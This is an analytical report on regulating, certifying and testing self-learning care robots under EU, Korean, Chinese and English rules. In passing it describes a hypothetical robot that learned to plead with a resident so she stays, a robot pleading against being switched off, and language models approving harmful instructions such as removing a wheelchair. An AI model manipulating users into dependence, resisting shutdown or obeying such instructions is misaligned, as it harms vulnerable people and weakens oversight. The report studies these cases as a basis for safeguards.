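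Green's evidence arguably counts against oversight only under bad conditions, and Sterz and colleagues show what better conditions would be. However, their four conditions do not specify how much knowledge or self-control is enough, so an overworked care home could declare all of them met after a one-hour training course.

Green's own proposal deals with this better. He wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it. A care home could gather this evidence over a few trial nights. It would stage faults, such as a robot that keeps talking to a sleeping resident or one that leads a colleague towards the exit, without telling the carer when to expect them. It would record how many faults the carer noticed, how long she took to respond and which of her other tasks went undone. If she missed too many, the home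 would have to run fewer robots, restrict what they may do at night or put a second person on duty.

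## What the law requires

European law places most duties on the company that makes the robot and few on the carer. Before selling the robot, the manufacturer must show that it meets the legal requirements, a step called the conformity assessment. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains, but an independent testing body must take part for a few categories.

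Three European laws also cover what a learning robot does after it is sold, and most of their rules on learning start to apply between December 2026 and August 2028.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) gives 14 January, but the EU has since corrected the date. Robots that reached the market under the old directive may stay there, so care homes will keep using robots that never had to meet the new rules.

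Machinery means, roughly, an assembly of linked parts with a drive, at least one of which moves. Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the word "robot" has no function in the text. Robots will still regularly fit the definition. A robot seal that moves its flippers probably does, while a talking tablet does not.

Section 1.2.1 of the regulation's Annex III sets special safety requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a system must not make the robot act beyond its defined task and movement space. A robot whose task is to walk residents between their rooms and the lounge must not learn to take them into the garden. But the maker writes the definition, and a task as broad as "keeping residents company" covers almost any conversation.

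The robot must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the maker must ensure that the data remain available for a year. Their only purpose is to prove to an authority, on a reasoned request, that the robot complies with the law. This rule does not give relatives access to the data, even if they want to know why the robot rolled into their mother.

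Finally, the regulation requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct the robot to maintain its inherent safety. This is the closest the regulation comes to the Potsdam demand that robots always remain controllable. It does not specify who must be able to correct the robot, so a maker could argue that remote access from its headquarters is enough. And because the purpose of the correction is safety, the duty does not obviously cover a robot that pesters a resident every afternoon without endangering her.

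Other parts of section 1.2.1 apply to every machine. The maker must prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. A robot may therefore learn which songs a resident likes, but it may not learn to drive closer to people because they respond more when it does. The maker's risk assessment must also cover hazards from the robot's intended evolution that are foreseeable at the time of sale.

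Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A robot therefore may not weigh the command against its own estimate of what is good for the user, as in the off-switch game. This rule does not cover a plea like Nao's, which comes before anyone presses the button.

### Emergency stops and psychological stress

Under section 1.2.4.3, a machine normally needs at least one emergency stop that people can easily identify, see and reach. The stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", so the maker of a wheeled robot must consider how stopping could affect a resident who is holding its arm. The stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

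A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. This exception probably covers a small tabletop robot that turns its head. The robot would still need a normal stop control, but the rules on stopping are mainly about movement and the power supply to moving parts, so it is unclear whether a robot that holds still but keeps talking has legally stopped.

The regulation addresses psychological stress. Section 1.3.7 requires makers to protect people against stress caused by interacting with the machine, and to adapt that protection to how people share a space or interact with it. The section on ergonomics requires them to reduce operators' psychological stress and to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration. Where relevant, self-evolving machines must also respond to people appropriately, in words and gestures, and communicate what they are going to do and why.

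A care robot that met all these requirements would be easier to live with, but it is doubtful how far the requirements protect residents. An operator is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A resident who gives the robot spoken commands may well be operating it, but one who only listens to it probably isn't. Section 1.3.7 is not restricted to operators, but it belongs to the rules on moving parts. It therefore fits a worker startled by a passing robotic arm better than a resident upset by a robot that mentioned her late husband.

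### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Under Annex I of the regulation, an independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning to protect people and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". If the maker builds such a system into a robot, the body assesses only that system, so nobody outside the company has to check how the robot talks.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and the testing company Intertek (2025) favours a broad interpretation. It points out that only a small share of machine-learning models keep learning once they are in use, but argues that the term should depend on what a system can do rather than when it learns. According to Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, even a frozen model, whose parameters are fixed once it is in use, may count as self-evolving if its training enables it to respond flexibly to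 new inputs.

The purpose of the list supports Intertek's interpretation. One reason for putting a product in the strictest category is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and nobody can determine all the outputs of a frozen neural network in advance, just as with one that keeps learning. But the regulation's wording counts against it. The text refers to the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour over the machine's life and to a "learning phase", and a frozen model has neither after the sale. If Intertek were right, almost any learned safety function would be self-evolving, so the word would add very little. As a testing company, Intertek also has a commercial interest in more products needing tests.

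The narrow interpretation seems more natural, but a maker cannot rely on it yet. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the first draft chapters of a guide to the regulation have appeared, and the finished guide may clarify the point. A cautious maker could bring in an independent body anyway, or avoid the problem by using a conventional sensor, without machine learning, that stops the wheels whenever something comes too close.

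### Robots for private homes

Article 2 of the Machinery Regulation exempts several kinds of electrical product that EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover, such as household appliances intended for domestic use, information technology equipment, and audio and video equipment. A companion robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so if it is also a household appliance, the Regulation does not apply.

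The regulation does not define household appliances. A robot vacuum cleaner is presumably one, and the maker of a companion robot could argue that its product is too, because it also plugs into a socket and serves a household. But an appliance usually does a household chore, and keeping a person with dementia company is not one. If the maker's argument succeeds, the regulation could cover the same robot when a nursing home buys a version for professional use, but not when a family buys the domestic version.

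The family would still have some protection under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products where more specific rules do not. It requires companies to consider a product's learning functions and the needs of older people and children, but it has no equivalent of the duty to keep the robot correctable at all times. This is a considerable gap because relatives look after most people in need of care at home and usually have no technician to call.

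### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI software whether or not it controls physical movement, and part of the Act already applies. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), its prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026, users must also be told that they are interacting with an AI system. A resident with dementia may forget this within minutes, so the requirement protects her less than it protects most people.

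Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The invented robot that learned to say "please don't leave me" is a useful test case. The resident's age or dementia could count as a vulnerability. She no longer rings her daughter, and this change in behaviour counts even though the maker never intended it. Harm is harder to establish. The Act's recitals include harm that builds up over time, but somebody would still have to show that the lost phone calls harmed her significantly. An authority might well act if she became severely depressed, but probably not if she only became somewhat lonelier.

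### Oversight, feedback loops and planned changes

The Act's detailed rules on control apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the maker, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a care home would struggle to show compliance if it left one exhausted carer in charge of ten robots.

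Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that continue learning after sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for later operations. The earlier example of the pleading robot resembles such a loop, although lawyers could dispute whether a plea is a "biased output".

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. A system that continues to learn does not need one for changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. These changes form a change envelope. The makers of a robot like the one in Barcelona could list all 252 combinations of situation and help and let the robot move among them, but the maker of a robot that runs on a language model with a growing memory could not draw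 up such a list.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy.

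Machinery is the only group of regulated products to which lawmakers decided the AI Act's high-risk rules should not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), the European Parliament wanted to exempt all regulated products from the Act, arguing that a second layer of rules would mean duplication and extra cost. The dispute nearly caused the negotiations to fail.

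Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises this as a "two-year limbo" in which makers of machinery have no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The criticism is only partly convincing, because the Machinery Regulation already limits what control systems may learn, and the AI Act's own rules for other regulated products will not apply before August 2028 either. However, the Machinery Regulation has no comparable rules on training data or bias. The gap will become more serious if the Commission misses its deadline.

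The Commission's instructions also omit Article 26, under which a care home must appoint competent overseers, and Article 43(4) on planned changes. They require the Commission to carry over the requirements on human oversight, feedback loops, quality management, logs, monitoring after the sale and reporting of serious incidents.

Under the Machinery Regulation's own test, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective measures, such as guards or better stability. Hardly any change in what a robot says to a resident would meet this test.

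### Three robots

Suppose a care home is considering three robots. The first is a tabletop robot that chats. The second also infers residents' emotions from their faces and voices. The third drives around, using software that has learned to avoid people. For the table, we assume that none of them is a toy or a medical device and that the exemption for household appliances does not apply.

| Robot | Machinery Regulation | AI Act | Independent assessment |
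|---|---|---|---|
| Only chats | Applies if parts of it move under power | Not high-risk; prohibitions and duty to inform users apply | Not required |
| Infers emotions | Same | In principle high-risk from 2 December 2027 | May be required, depending on the standards the maker applies |
| Has learned to avoid collisions | Strictest category if the software keeps learning; disputed if frozen | Requirements are to come through machinery law by 2 August 2028 | Required for the avoidance system if it is self-evolving |

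The chatting robot has the fewest duties, even if it learns from every conversation. Under the Omnibus, an AI system does not fulfil a safety function if it only provides user assistance or convenience. The provider determines the intended purpose, so the classification can change if the provider promises more. A robot sold as a treatment for depression would probably be a medical device, which is subject to much stricter rules.

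Whether the second robot performs emotion recognition under the AI Act depends on the data it uses. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or the voice, so a robot that concludes from a resident's words alone that she is sad is outside the definition. If the robot does use her face, the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which exempts only medical or safety uses, also becomes relevant, because a care home is a workplace. The robot may be allowed to assess the resident's mood but not that of the carer beside her, and the maker would need a reliable way to tell them apart.

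These rules could also discourage a useful safeguard. The observer described by Ramnauth and colleagues estimates a user's frustration to block unsuitable replies. If such a program analyses the voice or face, it may turn an ordinary chatting robot into a high-risk system. A maker could avoid the extra duties by leaving the safeguard out.

The third robot may get the most thorough outside check, but that check covers only the software that keeps it from hitting people. If the robot also chats and reads faces, each function has its own rules.

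### Liability when a learning robot does harm

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, determines when a manufacturer must pay compensation. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to turn it into national law. The 1985 rules continue to apply to robots delivered before then.

Injured people have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. Software now explicitly counts as a product, so the supplier of a robot's language model may be liable as well as the company that built the robot. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale and the specific needs of the people it is intended for. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop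 unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The maker of a learning robot could therefore argue that the robot was fine when delivered. The new directive rules out this defence where the defect is due to software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control.

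Proving a defect is still difficult for someone who cannot see inside the software. Suppose a robot that has learned its own way through a corridor knocks a resident over, and she breaks her hip. Under the directive, her case could go as follows:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a carer's statement and the accident report.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
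3. The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of accident, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
4. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its connection with her injury, is likely.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The Machinery Regulation becomes more useful to her at this point. Its safety records are meant only for authorities, but an established breach of its rules can support her claim for compensation.

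This is close to what the Potsdam citizens wanted, with liability centred on manufacturers. It does not fully protect carers, because the directive leaves other claims to national law. If a robot correctly reports a fall and nobody comes, the robot may not be defective, and the dispute will be about the home and its staff.

### Missed emergencies in South Korea

South Korea is developing an AI care service to watch over older and disabled people around the clock. According to the health ministry, 3.8 million people, or 7.5 percent of the population, may need care. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s AI care rollout leaves accountability for missed crises unresolved* reports that the ministry has already chosen contractors, although nobody has settled who is liable if the system overlooks an emergency.

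Harm could result from a defect in the software, poor management by the operator or a care worker's failure to respond. The institutions that train the workers and the local governments that oversee the project might share the blame. The published request for proposals does not divide liability among them. Seo Min-su, who heads the ministry's division for AI in welfare and care, considers this a matter for legislation rather than ethics guidelines and expects court precedents to help over time, though the first families to go to court will not have those precedents to rely on.

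Song Moon-sun, a research professor at Kangnam University, told the paper that older or disabled people could rarely prove a defect in a complex algorithm alone. She also fears that manufacturers could withhold records as trade secrets, and says that South Korea could consider "AI care liability insurance" to ensure that manufacturers meet their responsibility. The European directive addresses both of her concerns about evidence. It would help less with a missed emergency, because the court would first have to decide what people were entitled to expect of the robot. They should be able to expect a robot advertised as a fall detector to notice most falls, but perhaps not one sold for company.

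Care providers and suppliers can settle part of this by contract before anything goes wrong. The same report describes British guidelines on digital telecare, which recommend defining each party's role in handling failures from the bidding stage onwards. Under these guidelines, suppliers should also look for faults themselves and alert the care provider. A care home could include the same points in its contract for a robot without waiting for new legislation.

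### China's rules on human-like services

China regulates the emotional relationship between people and machines more directly. Its rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's largest technology companies, were withdrawing their human-like custom agents (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026).

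Draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025 illustrate the approach. They barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contacts, control users psychologically or make them dependent. The service had to let users leave easily and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human had to take over the conversation. A maker would have to check each of these points against the version in force.

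The draft required providers to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and it banned services that imitate those users' relatives. The ban would have made it illegal to provide a robot that speaks in the voice of a resident's dead husband, even if she asked for it.

Rules like these would apply to the pleading robot without proof of injury. A robot that begs people to stay would clearly conflict with the duty to let them leave easily, even if its maker argued that the goal was company, not dependence. One drawback is that the draft also expected providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, which means watching them closely. Another is that an emergency contact can become one more relative who interferes, as some of the people Meng and colleagues interviewed experienced with their apps.

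### Harm without an injury

In Europe, the resident who no longer rings her daughter would have few legal remedies. The robot has not touched her, and its conversation is not a safety function. Unless it reads her emotions from her face or voice, it is probably not high-risk, so the rules on feedback loops do not apply. The Product Liability Directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and growing lonelier or gradually losing touch with a friend is not an illness.

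Mahler considers it sensible for robot regulation to start with safety, a basic human need, but points out that this leaves the wider social questions open. Legislators have good reasons to be careful with these questions. Nobody can measure loneliness as reliably as the force of a collision. A law against everything that keeps older people from phoning their families would also have to cover television, and people have always been free to decide how to spend their evenings, even when their children disapprove.

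Unlike a television, a self-learning robot can find out what makes one particular person stay. This difference would justify a narrow rule for robots that learn from vulnerable people, requiring makers to disclose what the software rewards and forbidding them to reward the length of conversations or signs of attachment. An inspector could check this in the software and its documentation without proving that any resident had suffered. The rule would stop makers from training robots to displace human contact, although a robot can still do so by being pleasant and always available.

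## Quality assurance for a robot that changes

Quality assurance is the planned work of demonstrating, with evidence, that something meets its requirements and continues to meet them. The Potsdam citizens wanted it to cover both the manufacture and the use of care robots. If a robot learns, quality assurance also has to cover every change after manufacture. An inspector who examines the robot's software can establish what it rewards at the time of the inspection. If the maker then installs an update, or the robot keeps learning, somebody has to examine it again or show that the change did not matter.

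### The product, the change and the service

Assurance of the product covers the robot as delivered. The maker tests whether the stop switch works, whether residents understand the voice and how the robot handles sensitive subjects. Assurance of a change covers any difference between yesterday's robot and today's, regardless of whether it came from an update or from the robot's own learning. Assurance of the service covers how the home uses the robot, including where staff put it, who answers its alerts and who reads its logs.

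A home can have one of these without the others. Suppose a maker has tested a reminder robot thoroughly, and an update that softens its evening voice has also passed its tests. The home then puts the robot next to the television, and a resident misses every evening reminder. Only someone checking the service would notice the problem.

England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), checks whether providers deliver safe care with whatever technologies they use, but it does not assess or approve specific technologies, as its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* explains. A good rating therefore does not mean that the CQC has tested the provider's robot.

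### Whether learning cancels an approval

In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, observed that engineers had demanding methods for proving that aircraft autopilots and train brakes are safe, but did not apply them to systems such as assistive living robots. He thought the key problem was learning. Safety approval assumes that the approved system will never change, but a system that learns changes its behaviour by definition. He concluded that its certification is no longer valid once it has learned something.

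The premise about approval was a fair description of practice in 2017 and explains why autopilots do not learn. It is less accurate now, because some regulators approve a range of later changes together with the product. In October 2026, the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. According to *AI In Healthcare* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, evidence-gathering for medical devices will become more continuous over a product's life, because a single assessment before sale may give too little assurance about products that change. Most companion robots are not medical devices, so these reforms will not apply to them directly.

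The premise also overstates how constant ordinary machines are. Brakes wear out, and residents change even if the robot does not. A reminder that was loud enough in March may be too quiet for the same person in October. Approval of a fixed robot has always depended on someone noticing when conditions no longer match those of the test.

A change in a learning system undermines a piece of evidence only if the evidence depended on the part that changed, so the fact that such systems change is not enough to support Winfield's conclusion. Tests of an emergency stop that cuts the power through its own circuit remain valid whatever the robot learns to say. But if the stop command passes through the software that learns, the tests are in doubt after every night of learning. Engineers can therefore keep much of an approval valid by separating the learned parts from the safety functions.

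The argument remains strong for the learned behaviour itself. Winfield added that neural networks are black boxes, since nobody can understand why one made a decision. He called the assurance of learning systems "hard but not intractable", and suggested using AI without neural networks to avoid the black-box problem. Today a robot can hardly hold a conversation without a neural network, so an assessor has to rely largely on observing what the robot does, often enough to draw a conclusion.

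### Three thousand interactions without a failure

Suppose a maker wants to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions. A failure might be a reminder given to the wrong resident. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* interactions in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The maker needs so many clean interactions that a robot with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing them:

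0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

This means about 3,000 interactions without a failure. At 40 interactions a day, one robot needs 75 days to complete them. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 interactions, or almost four months.

If the software changes every night, each version has only 40 interactions. Forty interactions without a failure support only the claim that failures occur in fewer than about 1 in 14. After 75 days the maker has recorded 3,000 interactions without a failure, but they are spread over 75 versions, and residents will use a new version the next day.

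Using more robots produces the evidence faster only if the robots are alike. If 100 robots ran identical software and had 40 interactions a day each, they would produce the evidence in less than a day. But if each robot learned separately, there would be 100 different versions, each with only 40 interactions a day. This is a good reason for a maker to train one shared version instead of letting every robot learn on its own.

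The calculation assumes that the interactions are independent and resemble those still to come. Forty conversations a day with one cheerful resident are poor evidence of how the robot will behave with her neighbour, who is hard of hearing and frightened of machines. The test therefore has to include a range of residents, and even then the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated figure.

A target of 1 in 1,000 is also not very demanding. At 40 interactions a day, it permits one failure every 25 days, or one every two and a half days in a home with ten such robots. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) similarly note in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. For a failure that could kill someone, a home might want a rate below 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating this would take about 300,000 interactions without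 a failure, or more than 20 years for one robot. No trial can provide that, so the maker has to leave the function out or make the failure physically impossible.

A maker can shorten the wait by running, for example, 3,000 simulated conversations overnight with each new version and rejecting any version that fails. But simulated residents behave only in ways their programmers thought of, so passing these tests is weaker evidence than the same number of successful conversations with real people.

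### Approving changes in advance

Another solution is to assess the robot together with the range of changes it may later undergo, as the AI Act allows for high-risk systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for this for medical devices. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker may later make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled device software divides such a plan into three parts.

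The description of modifications lists the planned changes in enough detail to verify each one, and states whether a change will affect all devices or differ by location. The modification protocol explains how the maker will gather data, retrain the software, test it against preset criteria and release the update. A change that fails the criteria stays out of use. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes might affect one another. The device's intended use must stay the same throughout.

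This largely answers Winfield's argument for changes inside the envelope, because the assessor has approved the range as well as the starting point. But again, a maker cannot include a change it cannot describe, so a plan to "improve conversations over time" would give an assessor nothing to test.

A care home can ask for such a plan in its contract even where no law requires one. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), a commentary on personal software agents, warns that a general right to update a service may give the supplier considerable discretion over changes that matter to the customer. It recommends agreeing on the scope of the first deployment and on a way to assess and approve changes. It gives the example of a retailer that lets an agent check the status of an order but wants to assess separately whether the agent may request refunds. Similarly,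 a home could accept reminders to drink and decide separately on reminders to take medicine.

### An envelope for a reminder robot

In an invented example, a robot reminds residents to drink and to come to activities. Staff choose the initial settings for each resident, and the robot learns which variations work. A carer records whether the resident drank or came, and the software uses only this record as its reward, not the length of the conversation. A draft of the plan might contain the following limits.

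| What may change | Limits | Test before release | Trigger for rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 30 minutes before or after the time set by staff, in steps of 15 minutes | Software checks for clashes with meals, rest and visits | The resident misses two drinks in a row |
| Volume | Three levels that staff have tried with the resident | A carer listens to the loudest and quietest in the resident's room | The resident or a neighbour complains |
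| Repetitions | None, one or two, at least ten minutes apart | Trial with simulated residents who refuse, ignore the robot or agree without acting | A carer sees that the reminders upset the resident |
| Wording | Six recorded sentences | Staff and, where possible, the resident hear all six | Anyone objects to a sentence |

The reward, the stop functions, the alerts to carers and the rules on storing data stay fixed. The robot may propose new settings once a week, and they take effect only after a carer approves them. A rollback restores the settings that staff chose and suspends learning for that resident until someone has found the cause of the problem. Staff can also change any setting immediately by hand.

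The limits on how far the robot may move a scheduled time apply from the original time, not the latest one. Otherwise the robot could move a reminder 15 minutes later each week and be two hours late after eight weeks.

The impact assessment has to cover combinations of changes. A reminder to drink that comes half an hour late is usually harmless, and so is one that the robot does not repeat. On a hot day, the two together could leave a resident without a drink for too long, so the plan should forbid combining them in hot weather.

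Five reminder times, three volumes, three numbers of repetitions and six sentences make 270 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times would take 810,000 interactions. The maker might test a random mixture instead, but this could miss a faulty combination. Suppose 269 combinations always work, but the loudest, earliest reminder with two repetitions and one particular sentence fails one time in ten. A random test of 2,995 interactions would include this combination about 11 times, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that all 11 would succeed. If the robot later settled on this combination, a tenth of the resident's reminders would fail. The maker should therefore concentrate its tests on the combinations that look worst, rather than rely on the average.

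The plan depends on accurate records. If busy staff tick "drank" out of habit, the robot will learn from those ticks even when the person didn't drink, so someone should occasionally check the records against what is left in the cups.

### Testing whether people can control the robot

An envelope limits how the robot may change, but people must still be able to intervene when something goes wrong. The maker can test the switch, but only the home can test whether its own staff can reach and use it in the building.

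In a stop drill, a member of staff tries to stop the robot while an observer times the attempt. Some drills should take place at awkward moments, such as when the robot is moving, speaking, installing an update or disconnected from the network. In the experiment with Nao described earlier, only about half of those who tried to switch the robot off succeeded at the first attempt, so one successful demonstration by a salesperson proves little. After 20 successful drills in a row, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is still almost 14 percent. Bringing it below 5 percent takes 59 successful drills in a row, which a home with 30 staff could manage with two drills each. The home should repeat some of the drills after every update.

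Takeover drills can be part of the unannounced trial nights described earlier, and should include agency staff who have never seen the robot. A colleague plays the resident, and the robot stops in a corridor and calls for help. The observer times the carer and records whether she can tell when she has control.

Testing a robot on confused people is ethically difficult because a failure might distress them, so actors or experienced carers can play the residents at first. One might ask the same question nine times, another might agree to everything, and another might give an order and then deny having given it. Somebody should also say "make it go away" or push the robot's arm aside, because a person with dementia may not use the word the software treats as a stop command. People who know dementia well have to judge whether the performances are realistic. A small supervised trial with residents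 should follow, because an actor pretending to be confused still knows she is talking to a machine.

These tests cover the robot's behaviour on a single day. To check what it has learned since delivery, a technician can copy its model, memory and learned estimates to a test computer and turn off learning in the copy so the test does not alter it. The technician then runs the copy through the same 100 situations used at delivery. If the robot suggested ringing the family in 20 of them at delivery and the copy does so in only four, someone should find out why, even if each reply is faultless on its own. This check could have exposed the pleading robot's habit, but the robot learned it in only ten days, so a first check after six weeks would come rather late.

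### Testing which instructions a robot accepts

A robot that takes spoken instructions can also do harm by obeying them. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) tested several well-known language models on decisions a robot might have to make near people.

In one set of tests, researchers varied the description of a person, including disability, religion and nationality, and examined the models' decisions, such as whom the robot should trust or how close it should come. The models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "able-bodied". The researchers also asked the models to assess instructions in ordinary language. Every model approved at least one instruction that could lead to serious harm, and the accepted instructions included taking away a person's mobility aid, such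 as a wheelchair or cane.

The researchers assessed the models' answers, not robots moving among disabled people, and in a real robot a separate rule layer might have blocked some of these actions. The models are also old, since a first version of the paper appeared in 2024. The results therefore do not establish how a robot bought today would behave. They do show that a fluent, popular model can fail a test that any care assistant would pass, so a home should ask for results for the exact version in its robot. The maker has to run the tests again when it replaces the model.

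Care robots also need subtler tests than a list of forbidden orders. Putting a wheelchair away is normal once a resident is in bed, but it traps her if she is about to get up. An assessor could give the robot the same instruction in both situations and check whether it responds differently. A robot that refuses both times would avoid trapping the resident but would be of little help to the staff.

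### What England asks of care providers

On 20 November 2026, the British government set out its position in the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care. The guidance is non-statutory and applies only to England. It is primarily for local authorities, but its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care, including care homes. A short guide for practitioners accompanies it.

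The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) describes principles covering governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. In the announcement, Isabelle Trowler, Chief Social Worker at the Department for Education, states that organisations must take responsibility for governing AI, implementing it and supporting its use. Practitioners and their professional judgement are to remain central. A care home that buys a robot should therefore not expect its staff to work out the safeguards alone.

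The examples in the announcement mostly concern office work, such as summarising case notes, translating and searching records. In a pilot in Swindon, an AI tool cut social workers' administrative time by 63 percent and the time for writing up an assessment from four hours to one and a half. These savings are large, but the figures measure time, not errors. Social workers can also correct a draft before anyone acts on it, while a robot speaks to residents without anyone checking its words first.

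*Using AI in adult social care* (Department of Health and Social Care, September 2026) relies on professional review in the same way. If a provider uses AI in care planning, a member of staff must check that the plan is accurate. The department is less cautious about sensors that monitor residents. It writes that such a system can "think independently", much like a human, and alert carers. A manager who takes this literally may see little need to test whether the alerts arrive.

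The regulator's requirements are easier to apply to a robot. CQC states that, to comply with the regulations, providers using AI must continuously monitor and evaluate its outputs and processes. Staff need enough training and confidence to use it. Providers also have to assess risks, investigate when something goes wrong, explain the role of AI to the people in their care, and offer a non-digital alternative to anyone who needs one. For the reminder robot, this would mean regularly reviewing what it has learned, recording incidents, and having a carer remind residents who do not want the robot.

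One of the regulator's principles is that AI may enhance human decision-making but not replace it. This fits a learning robot badly, because a robot that chooses when to remind someone is making a small decision that a carer used to make. On a strict reading, the robot would not be allowed to choose anything. It seems more sensible to let a carer set the range of choices and approve the changes, as in the draft plan. The principles also leave open how often someone must review the robot and how many staff this takes, although the regulator warns that human oversight can increase workload.

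Providers had asked for more help before the November guidance appeared. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reported a charity's call for more support with introducing AI safely. A government-funded effort to identify and pass on new risks has also begun. As part of it, *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) draws together discussions from July and August with suppliers, local authorities and others. Robots that learn need this kind of exchange because a home may treat one robot's strange behaviour as an isolated case, while ten similar reports would point to the software.

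### The cost of certification

One objection to certification is that the cost of all these tests could keep useful robots out of care. If an assessment cost a hypothetical 200,000 euros, a maker with 10,000 robots in use would pay 20 euros per robot, but one with 100 robots would pay 2,000. The rule would favour large companies over a small firm that has designed its robot specifically for people with dementia. If every update needed a new assessment, the small firm might also stop issuing updates and leave known faults in place. A care home that cannot afford a certified robot may instead buy a tablet with a chat program that perhaps nobody has tested with confused people.

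Part of this cost is avoidable. The British trade association techUK argues in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* that buyers and suppliers can save money by reusing evidence instead of producing it again for each purchase. The paper deals with services such as energy and water, but the point also applies to care robots. A hundred homes don't each have to test the speech of the same robot version, although each has to run its own drills. The health department and NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the English health service, also plan an evidence standards framework for care technology, according to VODG's *Developing Evidence for Digital Technologies in Adult Social Care* (2026). This could spare makers from answering different questions for every buyer.

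A change envelope lowers the cost of assessment further, since one assessment covers many later changes. It also makes the cost depend on the robot's design. A robot that chooses among six recorded sentences is fairly cheap to assess, while one with a growing memory and free conversation is expensive. This is reasonable because the cost roughly follows the risk. Without an assessment, the residents would bear that risk, and many could not recognise it or agree to it.

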